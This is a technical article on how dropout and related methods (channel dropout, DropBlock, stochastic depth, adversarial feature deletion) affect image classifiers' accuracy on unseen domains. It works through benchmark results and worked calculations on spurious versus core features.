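# Dropout for domain generalisation: what randomly removing features does to accuracy on unseen domains

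## Dropout, domain generalisation and how accuracy on unseen domains is measured

Dropout sets randomly chosen parts of a neural network to zero at each training step, usually to stop the network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on some kinds of data, such as photographs and paintings, so that it also works on a kind absent from training, such as sketches. Several groups of researchers have adapted dropout to this problem, although it is not obvious that dropout suits it, because its inventors designed it for a different one.

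### The dropout operation

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit outputs a number, its activation, and each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of these activations. During training, dropout multiplies a layer's activations by a mask, a vector with one entry per unit. Each entry is independently 0 with probability p, the dropout rate, and 1 otherwise. Dropout then multiplies the remaining activations by 1/(1−p), which keeps each activation's expected value the same. The network makes its prediction from the result, and the weights attached to a zeroed unit get no update from that example. Each training example gets a new random mask. At test time, the network uses every unit without rescaling.

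For example, a layer might have four units with activations 2, 0.5, 1 and 3, and a dropout rate of 0.5. If the mask is (1, 0, 0, 1), the activations become (2, 0, 0, 3), and multiplying by 1/(1−0.5) = 2 gives (4, 0, 0, 6). If a unit in the next layer has weights 0.5, 1, −1 and 0.5, its input without dropout is 1 + 0.5 − 1 + 1.5 = 2. With this mask its input is 2 + 3 = 5, and with the opposite mask, (0, 1, 1, 0), it is 1 − 2 = −1. The average of 5 and −1 is 2, as is the average over all sixteen possible masks. Dropout therefore leaves the expected input to the next layer unchanged but adds a lot of noise.

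Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, trained without rescaling and shrank the weights at test time instead, which balances the expected input in the same way. Their p is the probability of keeping a unit, so a p of 0.8 is a dropout rate of 0.2. They often got the best results by dropping 20% of the input units and 50% of the hidden ones. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best comparable network without dropout had an error of about 1.60%, and dropout reduced this to 1.35%.

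They gave two reasons why this should work. One is that dropout discourages co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only because particular other units correct its mistakes. Since any of those other units may be dropped, each unit has to be useful alone or in many different combinations. They compared this with sexual reproduction, which keeps breaking up sets of genes that work well together, and with conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs all fifty to play their parts.

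The other reason is that dropout approximately averages many networks. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ "thinned" networks, one for each possible mask, and all of them share weights. Training with dropout amounts to training a random sample of these, and the full network at test time approximates the average of their predictions. The match is inexact because the expected values agree at the input to the next layer but not after the nonlinear functions that follow. For a linear model, one can also interpret dropout as a penalty on the weights.

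Both reasons concern overfitting to sampling noise. Srivastava and colleagues wrote that this noise produces complicated relationships that exist in the training set but not in test data "even if it is drawn from the same distribution". The conspiracy comparison does mention changing conditions, which makes it appealing to people who work on unseen domains, but all the tests in the paper used test data of the same kind as the training data.

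### Channels, blocks, layers and patches

Most work on domain generalisation uses convolutional networks, where ordinary dropout has a weakness. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, or channel, which records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. Neighbouring positions in a channel have nearly equal values, so if dropout zeroes one, the next layer still gets almost the same information from the one beside it. Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks*, found that ordinary dropout lengthened the training of their body-pose model without preventing overfitting. They say it only lowers the effective learning rate.

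Their remedy was SpatialDropout, or channel dropout, which makes one random draw per channel and zeroes either the whole map or none of it. *Don't ignore Dropout in Fully Convolutional Networks* (2019) describes the effect as removing a given feature from the entire image, so that later layers must use a combination of the others. It also notes that one filter may respond to different things in different parts of the image, so a channel corresponds only roughly to a feature.

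*DropBlock* (Ghiasi, Lin and Le, 2018) zeroes square regions of a feature map. It resembles ordinary dropout when the block size is one and channel dropout when the block is as large as the map. Each chosen centre removes a whole square, so only a few centres are needed. To drop a tenth of the map in 7×7 blocks, the method picks roughly one position in 500, before a correction for the edges.

Stochastic depth randomly removes whole layers during training. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, applied it to residual networks, in which a signal can bypass a block of layers and still reach the next block. In a network of 54 blocks, about 40 were active at an average training step. All 54 are used at test time, with each block's output scaled by the probability that the block was kept during training.

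Cutout blanks a random square of the input image. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) did no rescaling at test time and regarded the method as closer to data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) than to dropout. Their first version covered the parts of each image to which the network had responded most strongly, often heads, legs or wheels. They dropped this targeting because random squares of a fixed size did just as well. The test images in that comparison were like the training images, so the result may not hold for an unseen domain, where the choice of what to remove could matter more.

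Ghiasi and colleagues compared the variants on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, using a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer residual network. The plain network classified 76.51% of the validation images correctly. Cutout reached 76.52%, ordinary dropout 76.80%, DropPath (which also drops layers) 77.10%, channel dropout 77.41% and DropBlock 78.13%. Structured dropping helped, but the results span only 1.6 points, and they all measure in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out data like the training data. Maps of what the networks responded to also showed that DropBlock spread the response over several regions of the picture, though the method does nothing to keep those regions on the object.

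### Unseen domains and shortcuts

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed pictures of cows to a commercial image recogniser. For a cow on an alpine pasture, its top label was "cow", with confidence 0.99. For cows on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". The animal's shape is a core feature because its relation to the label holds wherever the picture comes from. Grass is a spurious feature because it predicts "cow" in most collections of photographs but not on a beach. A spurious feature becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it.

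A formal version splits the input x into a core part and a spurious part, and gives the spurious part its own implied label b. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines the rate of bias-conflicting examples as ρ = 1 − P(y = b), the share of training examples whose true label y differs from b. If 5% of the cows in a training set stand on sand and 5% of the camels on grass, ρ is 0.05. Those examples are the only evidence in the data that the background is the wrong thing to learn, so there is no such evidence when ρ is zero.

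An ordinary test set does not reveal this problem. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned location. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have passed the first test, and only images that differed systematically from the training data could distinguish between them.

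Domain generalisation tests a model on data from a different distribution than its training data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defines each domain as a dataset with its own joint distribution of images and labels. The model trains on several labelled source domains, and its accuracy is then measured on a target domain from which it has seen no data. In domain adaptation, by contrast, unlabelled target images are available during training. Without target data, every method has to assume that something about the relation between image and label stays the same across domains, and nobody can check that assumption beforehand.

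The usual baseline is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It pools the source data and minimises the average loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, ℓ measures the error on one example and n is the number of training examples. ERM makes no use of the fact that the data come from several domains. Some papers call the same thing DeepAll. ERM does not always mean training without dropout: in DomainBed, the test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built, every ResNet-50 has a dropout layer before its last layer, and the random search over settings picks a rate of 0, 0.1 or 0.5.

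### Holding out one domain at a time

Researchers typically train a network on all domains but one and measure its accuracy on the one left out. They repeat this with each domain left out in turn and report the mean accuracy. On a benchmark with four domains, the reported mean therefore comes from at least four separately trained networks.

Papers in this area often use the same five image benchmarks. The sizes below are from DomainBed. The last column gives the mean accuracy that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained with ERM and a ResNet-50, choosing settings on held-out source data.

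| Benchmark | Domains | Classes | Images | ERM, unseen domains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photos, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 7 | 9,991 | 85.7 |
| VLCS | Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 5 | 10,729 | 77.4 |
| Office-Home | art, clipart, product, real | 65 | 15,588 | 67.5 |
| Terra Incognita | four camera-trap locations | 10 | 24,788 | 47.2 |
| DomainNet | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 345 | 586,575 | 41.2 |

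Dropout papers use the PACS benchmark most readily. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* because they thought the existing benchmarks were too easy. VLCS, for instance, consists of four collections of ordinary photographs that differ mainly in how people gathered them. Accuracy was 10.0% lower on unseen domains than on familiar ones in VLCS, and 20.2% lower in PACS. The seven PACS classes are dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person.

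The PACS domains differ in size and difficulty. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photos, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, so holding out the sketches removes 39% of the images from training. The ERM average of 85.7% comes from 97.8% on photos, 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and about 78% on cartoons. Sketches and cartoons therefore account for most of the room for improvement. The photo figure calls for caution because the network had already trained on ImageNet photographs, so photos were unseen only during the later training on PACS.

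*Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced Office-Home, which contains images of everyday objects. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018) introduced DomainNet, which is by far the largest dataset. DomainNet also has the widest gaps in accuracy between domains, a difference that is lost in the average. ERM scored 60.6% on real images and 12.8% on quickdraw, a domain of very rough drawings.

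Terra Incognita is the dataset closest to the cow-on-the-beach example. Its images come from fixed camera traps triggered by animals, so the background at each location is almost constant. The original dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations, and DomainBed uses a version with four. Beery and colleagues trained on ten locations and got an error of 19.06% on other days at those locations, against 41.04% at nine new ones. When they cropped the images to the animals, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. The surroundings therefore did hurt accuracy, but the error at new locations was still more than twice the error at old ones. Lighting, camera angle and the background left inside the crop may account for some of the remaining gap.

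The domains in these benchmarks differ mostly in how the pictures look. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in all five, the domain probably carries no information about which label belongs to which image. A method that does well on PACS could still fail on a harder kind of dataset, in which a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses between training and test.

### When in-distribution gains do not carry over

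The drop in a model's accuracy between its training images and a target domain has two parts. The first, from the training images to held-out images of the same source domains, is overfitting as Srivastava and colleagues use the term. The second is the drop from those held-out images to the target domain.

In a hypothetical collection of images with equal numbers of cows and camels, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A network learns to classify by background and also memorises quirks of individual images, so it scores 100% in training and 92% on held-out images. Dropout suppresses the memorising and raises the held-out score to 95%, the most that background alone can give. In a target domain where both animals appear on grass and sand equally often, the network scores 50% with or without dropout. Dropout leaves the background rule in place because the rule holds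 throughout the source data, and more data of the same kind would have confirmed it.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. In an experiment on images of trucks and buses, *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) strengthened the correlation between the colour white and the class "truck" in the training data, from a probability of 0.75 to 0.9. Accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, while the detection score for trucks on an unbiased test set fell by 21%.

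Researchers who adapt dropout to unseen domains start from this gap. Michalkiewicz, Faraki and colleagues (2023) write in *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters* that standard variants, including DropBlock and channel dropout, help when training and test data share a distribution but stop being effective under a large domain shift. Guo, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *PLACE dropout*, likewise regard most earlier variants as designed for similar training and test data. Both groups were proposing a replacement, which is a reason to check the measurements before accepting their claims, and the replacement from Guo and colleagues also drops channels at random. Guo and colleagues use "overfitting" more broadly than the 2014 paper did. They measure it as the difference between the loss on source training data and the loss on target test data, which adds the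 two drops together, so a method can reduce the total without making the model rely less on the shortcut.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, however, found that plain ERM with a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning beat the published results they compared it with. They concluded that standard ways of improving in-distribution accuracy are also very effective on unseen domains. They describe augmentation as feature removal, which helps if the practitioner is lucky enough to remove the correlations that change between domains. Ordinary dropout relies heavily on that luck, because it is as likely to remove a channel that responds to horns as one that responds to grass.

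## What random removal does to a linear model

Ordinary dropout removes grass and horns equally often. If a prediction rests mainly on grass, though, removing grass changes it much more than removing horns does, and raises the training loss more. Dropout can therefore discourage heavy dependence on one feature even though it removes features at random. For a linear model with squared loss, this effect has an exact formula.

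### The penalty that averaging over masks adds

A linear model multiplies each feature xⱼ by a weight wⱼ and predicts the sum, ŷ = Σ wⱼxⱼ. Its squared loss on an example with label y is (y − ŷ)². Dropout replaces each xⱼ with x̃ⱼ = rⱼxⱼ/(1−p), where rⱼ is the feature's mask entry, so the noisy prediction is Σ wⱼx̃ⱼ.

Because of the factor 1/(1−p), the noisy prediction still equals ŷ on average. The average square of a random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so the loss averaged over masks is (y − ŷ)² plus the variance of the noisy prediction. The mask entries are independent, so the variances of the separate terms add up. Each rⱼ has variance p(1−p), and dividing by (1−p)² turns this into p/(1−p). The result is

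E[(y − Σ wⱼx̃ⱼ)²] = (y − ŷ)² + λ Σ xⱼ²wⱼ², with λ = p/(1−p),

where E is the average over masks. Dropout thus amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty, whose strength λ is 0.11 at a dropout rate of 0.1, 1 at 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. Srivastava and colleagues derived the same result and identified it as a form of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights.

The formula describes the loss that training minimises on average. In practice, each training step uses random masks, which add noise to the weights. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber analyse those steps directly for linear regression. According to *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024), there is still little theory of this kind.

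The product wⱼxⱼ is feature j's contribution to the prediction, and the penalty is λ times the sum of the squared contributions. Because of the squaring, one large contribution adds more to the penalty than several small ones with the same total. Suppose a feature appears in two identical copies. The model makes the same predictions whether it puts the whole weight on one copy or half on each, but the even split halves the penalty. With k copies, an even split divides the penalty by k, so dropout favours spreading weight over redundant features.

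Weight decay, the standard penalty μ Σ wⱼ², also spreads weight, but it depends on the units of measurement. Expressing a length in centimetres instead of metres makes the feature's values 100 times larger, so the model needs a weight only a hundredth as large, and the weight-decay penalty on that feature falls by a factor of 10,000. The dropout penalty doesn't change, because it depends on the feature's contribution, weight times value, which stays the same. Weight decay therefore favours features with large values, regardless of how well they predict the label. If all features have the same average square, the two penalties coincide for a linear model with squared loss. Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, proved that dropout is also unaffected by feature scale in deep networks with squared loss and rectified linear units, which output zero for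 negative inputs.

### Two core features against one spurious feature

Suppose the labels +1 and −1 are equally common, and three features take the same two values. Two are core features that each agree with the label 80% of the time. The third is spurious and agrees with the label 95% of the time in the source data. The three features are independent given the label.

If a feature agrees with the label at rate q, the average of y·xⱼ is m = 2q − 1, which is 0.6 for a core feature and 0.9 for the spurious one. The average of xⱼxₖ for two different features is mⱼmₖ, because of the independence. Setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives, for each feature j,

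(1+λ)wⱼ + mⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ mₖwₖ = mⱼ.

Adding and subtracting mⱼ²wⱼ turns this into (1+λ−mⱼ²)wⱼ = mⱼ(1 − Σ mₖwₖ), where the sum now runs over all three features. The last bracket is the same for every feature, so each weight wⱼ is proportional to mⱼ/(1+λ−mⱼ²).

In the interesting examples, both core features are right and the spurious one is wrong, as with a cow on a beach. The table compares the core features' combined weight with the spurious feature's weight. These weights are comparable only within a row, because the common factor differs between rows.

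| Dropout rate p | λ | Two core features together | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.88 | 4.74 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.124 | 0.098 |

The core features outweigh the spurious feature above a dropout rate of about 0.54. With the common factor included, raising the dropout rate from 0 to 0.5 cuts the spurious feature's weight from 0.74 to 0.36 and raises each core feature's weight slightly, from 0.15 to 0.17, so some weight moves from the spurious feature to the core features.

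Below the threshold, the model's prediction always matches the spurious feature. Above it, the prediction matches the two core features when they agree and the spurious feature when they disagree. The accuracies below follow from these two rules.

| Spurious feature in the test data | Accuracy, p below 0.54 (%) | Accuracy, p above 0.54 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| agrees with the label 95% of the time, as in training | 95.0 | 94.4 |
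| agrees 50% of the time | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| agrees 5% of the time | 5.0 | 65.6 |
| missing (always 0), ties broken at random | 80.0 | 80.0 |

A high dropout rate lowers accuracy by 0.6 points on the source data and raises it by 30 points or more where the correlation vanishes or reverses. Anyone who chose the rate by accuracy on held-out source data would therefore set it too low.

The gain depends on having two core features. With only one, the core and spurious weights are in the ratio of 0.6/(0.64+λ) to 0.9/(0.19+λ), and the second is larger for every λ. As the dropout rate approaches 1, this ratio approaches 0.6 to 0.9, so the prediction still follows the spurious feature when the two disagree. The spurious feature also outweighs the two core features at every dropout rate if it comes in two identical copies, because splitting the weight between the copies halves its penalty. Dropout favours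 information that occupies more features, and in a photograph the grass may well occupy as many as the cow. The example also takes the core features as given, whereas a network has to learn them in its hidden layers.

### Logistic regression

Most classifiers use the logistic loss or its version for several classes. For a score s = Σ wⱼxⱼ and a label of ±1, this loss is ln(1 + exp(−ys)). Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended the analysis to generalised linear models, a family that includes both linear and logistic regression. Averaging over masks again gives the original loss plus a penalty. For logistic regression the penalty has no simple closed form, but a second-order approximation gives

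½ λ Σᵢ πᵢ(1−πᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²wⱼ²,

where πᵢ is the model's probability that example i has the label +1, and xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in that example. The new factor πᵢ(1−πᵢ) is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when it is confident. A feature can therefore have a large weight at little cost if it is usually zero and the model is confident whenever it is not.

Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 useful features, each active in only 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. On test examples where some of the useful features were active, logistic regression was 73% accurate with dropout and 66% accurate with weight decay. On all test examples, the figures were 55% and 53%. Text also has many rare but informative words, and on a collection of film reviews, dropout raised accuracy from 87.14% to 88.70%.

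These tests again used data of the same kind for training and testing. In an unseen domain, a preference for rare, predictive features could reduce accuracy. For example, if a photographer's watermark appears on only a few pictures, all of them of horses, the penalty is as light on the watermark as on an unusual but genuine sign of a horse. Because the penalty in these models does not depend on the labels, Wager and colleagues could estimate it more accurately using unlabelled text, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a core feature from a spurious one with the same pattern of values.

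The approximation also misses a limit on how far dropout spreads weight across features. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (Helmbold and Long, 2014) analyses the exact penalty and shows that if only one feature has a nonzero weight, the penalty never exceeds p·ln 2, where p is the dropout rate, however large the weight becomes. At a dropout rate of 0.5, this limit is 0.35. Removing the feature makes the score zero and the loss ln 2, while keeping it hardly changes a confident prediction. If two features push the score in opposite directions on some examples, the penalty grows without bound as their weights increase.

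Dropout can favour one good feature over many that disagree. Helmbold and Long constructed data in which one feature is right 90% of the time, while a majority vote among the other features is always right, but only by a single vote. With more than 125 features, light weight decay learns this majority vote. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 gets at least 10% of examples wrong, because randomly removing half the features often overturns a one-vote majority. Part of the contrast comes from comparing light weight decay with heavy dropout. But at the same two settings, Helmbold and Long also found that weight decay does far worse than dropout on data in which one feature is almost always right but has small values. Dropout relies on that feature, while weight decay gets at least 30% of examples wrong.

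The three-feature example also comes out differently under logistic loss. The best score for any set of features is the log-odds of the label given those features. Since the features are independent given the label, this score is a sum of one term per feature, with a weight of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for each core feature and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the spurious one. The same weights are best for every mask, so averaging over masks leaves their proportions unchanged. The two core weights add up to only 2.77, so the spurious feature outweighs the core features at every dropout rate. The crossover at 0.54 comes from squared loss. Strong weight decay would let the core features outweigh the spurious one under logistic loss too, because it makes the weights roughly proportional to m.

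Dropout still changes how logistic regression treats redundant features. At very high rates, nearly every mask that keeps any feature keeps only one, so each weight approaches the best value for that feature alone. Three identical copies of one core feature get a total weight of 1.39 without dropout, but 4.16 as the rate approaches 1, compared with 2.94 for the spurious feature. The core feature then determines the prediction, though accuracy on the source data drops from 95% to 80%. Copies of a spurious feature gain weight in the same way.

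Zhang and Bottou (2024), in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, describe dropout, weight decay and feature bagging (averaging models trained on random subsets of the features) as equivalent ways to make a linear model learn more features. They illustrate this with a logistic regression in which every feature predicts the label perfectly. For the proof they cite Srivastava and colleagues, but that proof derives the link between dropout and weight decay only for squared loss, and Helmbold and Long constructed examples showing that the link fails for logistic loss.

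Zhang and Bottou are nevertheless right about dropout in their own example. Without dropout, one perfect feature can bring the loss close to zero, so using the others can barely reduce it further. With dropout at rate p, a model that relies on one feature has an average loss of at least p·ln 2. A model that relies on all n features can reduce this to pⁿ·ln 2, because its score is zero only when dropout removes all of them. For three features and a rate of 0.5, the two losses are 0.35 and 0.09. Zhang and Bottou consider a shift in which some features are missing from the target domain and have the value zero, and the extra features clearly help there.

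### Deleting the most damaging features

Researchers were preparing classifiers for missing features before dropout existed. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) were concerned with cameras that have dead pixels and spam filters that rely on a word like "hurricane", which may soon vanish from spam. They considered training for random deletion but assumed the worst case instead, because nobody can know beforehand how features will disappear.

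Globerson and Roweis treat training a linear classifier as a game against an adversary who may set up to K features to zero in each example. The adversary knows the weights and the labels, and deletes the features whose removal increases the loss most. For an example with label y (+1 or −1) and score s, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − ys), which is zero once the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Feature j adds y·wⱼxⱼ to ys, so the worst deletion removes the K features for which this product is largest. If those K products add up to d, the loss becomes max(0, 1 − ys + d). Globerson and Roweis minimised the sum of these losses plus a penalty on the squared weights, and showed that this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

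They compared the method with an ordinary support vector machine, which uses the same loss and penalty without the adversary. In an artificial problem with one highly informative feature out of 20, they deleted that feature from a growing share of the test examples. The support vector machine's error rose, while the new method's stayed roughly constant. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 50 training images per digit, they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from each test image, and the new method again lost less accuracy. The adversary chose pixels that helped distinguish the digits, and without them a five looked much like a three. On spam, the new method made fewer errors even with nothing deleted, perhaps because the emails changed over time or because the support vector machine overfitted.

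In the digit and spam tests, Globerson and Roweis chose K using held-out examples with the same amount of deletion as the test examples. Domain generalisation does not allow this, since it would require data from the target domain.

Worst-case deletion handles the three-feature example better than random removal does. Suppose the adversary deletes one feature per example, and the spurious feature has a larger weight than either core feature. The adversary deletes the spurious feature whenever it is right, so the extra weight brings no benefit, but it adds to the loss whenever the feature is wrong. The best weight for the spurious feature is therefore no larger than that of a single core feature, and the two core features together can always outweigh it. This method doesn't require knowing which feature is spurious, but it does require the spurious information to be in a single feature. With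 two copies, the adversary would have to delete both.

### Dropout as the answer to an adversary

Ordinary dropout is also the best response to a weaker adversary. *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2020) studies a game between a statistician and an opponent called nature. The statistician chooses the parameters of a generalised linear model to minimise the expected loss (the negative log-likelihood). Nature tries to maximise it by multiplying each feature xⱼ by a random number ξⱼ.

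Nature can choose any distribution for each multiplier ξⱼ that has mean 1 and values between 0 and 1/(1−p). The multipliers must be independent of one another, of the features and of the label. The theorem's only other assumption is that the expected loss is finite for all such noise, which is always true when the starting distribution is the training sample. The theorem therefore applies even if the data don't follow the statistician's model.

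Under these conditions, Blanchet and colleagues proved that nature's most damaging choice is dropout noise. The parameters that minimise the dropout loss therefore also minimise the worst-case loss, which makes them the minimax solution. These parameters and the dropout noise form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

The proof uses the fact that, for a given label, the loss is a convex function of the score. Moving the noise towards the ends of its interval while keeping its mean fixed therefore cannot lower the average loss. The most extreme noise takes only the values 0 and 1/(1−p), and it must be 0 with probability p to have a mean of 1. This noise maximises the average loss whatever parameters the statistician has chosen.

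The theorem guarantees that if a test distribution arises from the training sample through noise of the permitted kind, the model's expected loss on it is no larger than its dropout loss on the training sample. Blanchet and colleagues extend the result to the hidden units of certain networks with one hidden layer.

### From missing features to reversed correlations

An unseen domain can differ from the source data in ways that nature's noise cannot produce. At a dropout rate of 0.5, nature can multiply a feature by anything from 0 to 2, which can erase or double the feature but cannot change its sign. The noise also has mean 1 and is independent of everything else, so the average of y·xⱼ is the same in every distribution that nature can choose. For the spurious feature in the example, that average is always 0.9. It would be 0 in a domain where the feature carried no information and −0.9 in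 one where the correlation reversed, so the guarantee covers neither case at any dropout rate. Accuracy under reversal improved from 5% to 65.6% because there were two core features and a squared loss. With one core feature, it stays at 5% at every dropout rate.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a feature that is missing from a whole domain. If a model has learned to use colour and the target domain is black-and-white sketches, the multiplier for colour is 0 in every image, so its mean is 0 instead of 1. The method of Globerson and Roweis does prepare a model for this, if at most K features carry the colour.

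Blanchet and colleagues also concede that multiplicative noise applied to the training sample will generally not reproduce the true distribution of the data, so the guarantee does not strictly cover even new data of the same kind. They therefore recommend a dropout rate proportional to 1/√n for n training examples, with the constant set so that the dropout loss exceeds the true loss with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This rule suits sampling noise, which shrinks as the sample grows, and with unlimited data the recommended rate falls to zero. The three-feature calculation assumes unlimited source data, yet the rate there must still be above 0.54.

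A stronger adversary that could also reverse every feature's relation to the label would not solve the problem, because the core features would then be as suspect as the spurious one and the safest weights would all be zero. Protecting against a reversal in the background alone requires some information or assumption about which features to distrust.

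## Why dropout can leave a shortcut in place

In the three-feature example, the core and spurious features were equally simple, since each was a single number that the model only had to weight. In a photograph, they usually differ in complexity. A network can detect grass from a few patches of green, but to detect a cow's shape it has to combine many edges in the right arrangement. A network also has hidden layers, where it can store the same information in many units. Both this redundancy and the difference in complexity make it harder for dropout to weaken a shortcut.

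### Combinations survive less often than single features

Some labels depend on features only in combination. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1, and the label is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. The label then equals the product x₁x₂, but either feature alone agrees with it only half the time. This is a form of the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, call this an interaction of order two. An interaction of order k is an effect of k variables together that no smaller group of them can explain.

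An interaction among k variables reaches the network intact only if dropout keeps all k, which happens with probability (1−p)ᵏ at dropout rate p. At a rate of 0.5, a single feature survives in 50% of training steps and a combination of four in 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. Lengerich and colleagues report 12.5% for four variables, but their formula gives that value for three. They also show that the average gradient from an interaction shrinks by the same factor, so a network with dropout learns high-order interactions more slowly.

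Their formula leaves out the usual rescaling of the kept features by 1/(1−p). With rescaling, the average of a product of k features stays the same, but its noise grows quickly with k. Suppose the features are all ±1, the label is the product of k of them, and the model predicts w times that product. The squared loss averaged over masks is 1 − 2w + w²/(1−p)ᵏ. This is smallest at w = (1−p)ᵏ, so the factor that rescaling removes from the average reappears in the learned weight.

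Lengerich and colleagues studied chance patterns. Among 25 features there are 300 pairs and 12,650 groups of four, so a large network can easily find a combination that fits the training labels by chance. The researchers trained networks on 1,500 examples whose labels were pure noise and measured how much of each network's output came from interactions of each order. In networks with 32 units per hidden layer, higher dropout rates reduced the learned effects overall, and the high-order ones most. Weight decay did this only weakly, and at strengths above 0.2 the networks learned constant functions.

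The same pressure does harm when the interactions are real. Lengerich and colleagues added k random features to a collection of newsgroup posts, along with an extra class that was correct whenever all k features exceeded 0.5. They report that the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.125 for k = 3. The differences in accuracy were small, though. For k = 3, accuracy was 41% at rates of 0.125 and 0.25, and 39% without dropout. On New York bicycle hire data, where demand depends on combinations of daily and weekly cycles, the best rate was zero.

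When Lengerich and colleagues write of "spurious" interactions, they mean these chance patterns and not shortcuts. The step to shortcuts is therefore an inference: if the shortcut is one simple feature and the core signal is a combination, dropout may favour the shortcut. A small calculation shows how this could happen. Let the label be x₁x₂, and let a spurious feature s agree with it 95% of the time. The model predicts a weighted sum of s and the product x₁x₂, and dropout acts on all three inputs. Minimising the squared loss averaged over masks gives these weights:

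| Dropout rate p | Weight of the product x₁x₂ | Weight of the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Without dropout, the model ignores the spurious feature s and classifies every example correctly. Above a dropout rate of about 0.16, s has the larger weight and determines every prediction. Accuracy falls to 95% on the source data, and to 5% in a domain where s agrees with the label only 5% of the time. In the earlier example with two separate core features, a high dropout rate had the opposite effect.

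This reversal depends on squared loss, as the earlier crossover did. Under logistic loss, the best model puts an ever larger weight on the product at any dropout rate below 1, because the product is always right when it survives. The reversal also depends on the core signal having only one form. If there were eleven separate combinations of four features, each sufficient by itself, at least one would survive a dropout rate of 0.5 in 51% of steps, about as often as a single shortcut feature does. And if the shortcut is the complicated feature, such as a particular arrangement of objects in the background, dropout discourages the model from using it.

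### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Even when the best possible model uses the core signal, training may not find that model. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest predictive feature and neglect more complex ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial data to measure this bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They define a feature as simpler if a classifier using it alone needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. In a linear feature, negative examples lie on one side of zero and positive ones on the other, so one piece is enough. In a seven-slab feature, the classes alternate across seven bands, so the classifier needs six pieces.

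To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's value in each test example with a random value from the same data, which breaks the feature's link to the label and leaves the other features alone. They tested several kinds of network trained on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Accuracy fell to chance when they randomised the simple feature, but didn't change when they randomised all the complex features together, even when there were 249 of them. The same kinds of network could learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy with them once the simple feature was removed.

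The bias persisted when the simple feature was less predictive. When a linear feature allowed only 95% accuracy and 49 slab features each allowed 100%, the networks scored about 95%. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and none improved on this. They also joined handwritten digits to photographs, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks, including a ResNet-50, relied on the digit alone, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs.

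*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) explains how learning one feature can keep a network from learning another. With logistic loss, an example with label y and score s has a gradient with respect to the score of size 1/(1 + exp(ys)). In an untrained network, the score is near zero and the gradient is about 0.5. Once a shortcut has raised ys to 5, the gradient is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The network already classifies the example correctly, so the example contributes almost nothing to learning its other features.

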